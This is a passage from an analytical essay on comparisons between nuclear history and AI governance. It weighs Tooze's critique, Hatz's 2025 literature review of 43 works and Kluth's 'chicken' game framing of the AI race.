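In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) argues that such comparisons are popular because they are consoling. On his account, people who feel uncertain turn to history and pick a story that ended well, such as an arms race that the superpowers managed. This fits Bill Gates's "so far so good", but it fits Elon Musk's warnings poorly. It is also no objection to someone who chooses the Cuban missile crisis as a comparison for AI precisely because it nearly ended in war.

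### Hatz's defense

The best general reply to these objections is Hatz's 2025 review of research that uses nuclear history to study AI. She searched academic databases and the web for works in English, then screened their titles, abstracts and introductions. She kept 43 that focused on AI risks or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear field. She left out works that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory, and works that recommended nothing for AI. The 43 deal with four kinds of problem:

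- Early control of a new technology: Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got past the security at Los Alamos. He concluded that AI developers should not postpone safety research in the hope that secrecy will preserve their lead, because rivals would be close behind.
- International security: Jeffrey Ding examined American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The more complex the technology, the more the two sides had to trust each other, since each risked exposing secrets.
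- International institutions: Many works discuss an IAEA for AI, and most of them stress the model's limits.
- Safety rules within a country: Trout looked at nuclear laws that make a plant's operator liable for accidents, limit the amount and require insurance, as a precedent for AI.

Hatz mainly finds that nuclear history can be useful to researchers even where AI is very different. It gives them concepts, such as deterrence, that help describe a rivalry precisely. It also provides warnings, and the differences are useful here because researchers learn something by working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Finally, it makes bold proposals respectable, as the Baruch Plan does for international control of AI.

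Ord's argument concerns spies and secrecy, so pointing out that AI is software does not answer it. But Hatz chose works in a way that favors her conclusion, and she did not test whether the lessons in those works were good. She also reports that having only one nuclear age to learn from is a problem.

Her defense only partly covers public slogans. A researcher has space to explain which features of the nuclear case apply to AI, but someone who hears "a Manhattan Project for AI" has to fill in the history and may get it wrong. A slogan can still be harmless shorthand for a detailed proposal. When OpenAI's founders proposed something like an IAEA in 2023, for example, they listed the powers they wanted it to have. The Genesis Mission order, however, referred to the Manhattan Project but did not copy its organization.

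Popular writing can meet Hatz's standard too. In the newspaper column *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth recalls that Oppenheimer compared the superpowers in 1953 to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. Kluth thinks the AI race is closer to chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Suppose each country scores 3 if both hold back, 4 if it races alone, 2 if it holds back alone, and 1 if both race. Holding back is then the best reply to a rival who races, which is not true in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. But each side gains by convincing the other that it will never hold back. A reader can dispute Kluth's choice of game on a specific point, namely whether a race that nobody abandons is the worst outcome for both.

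The nuclear comparison makes bold proposals respectable, whether they are good or bad. This is the only function it serves as well in a slogan as in a scholarly article. The nuclear history that makes international control of AI chips thinkable also makes a crash program for superintelligence or a missile strike on a data center thinkable.
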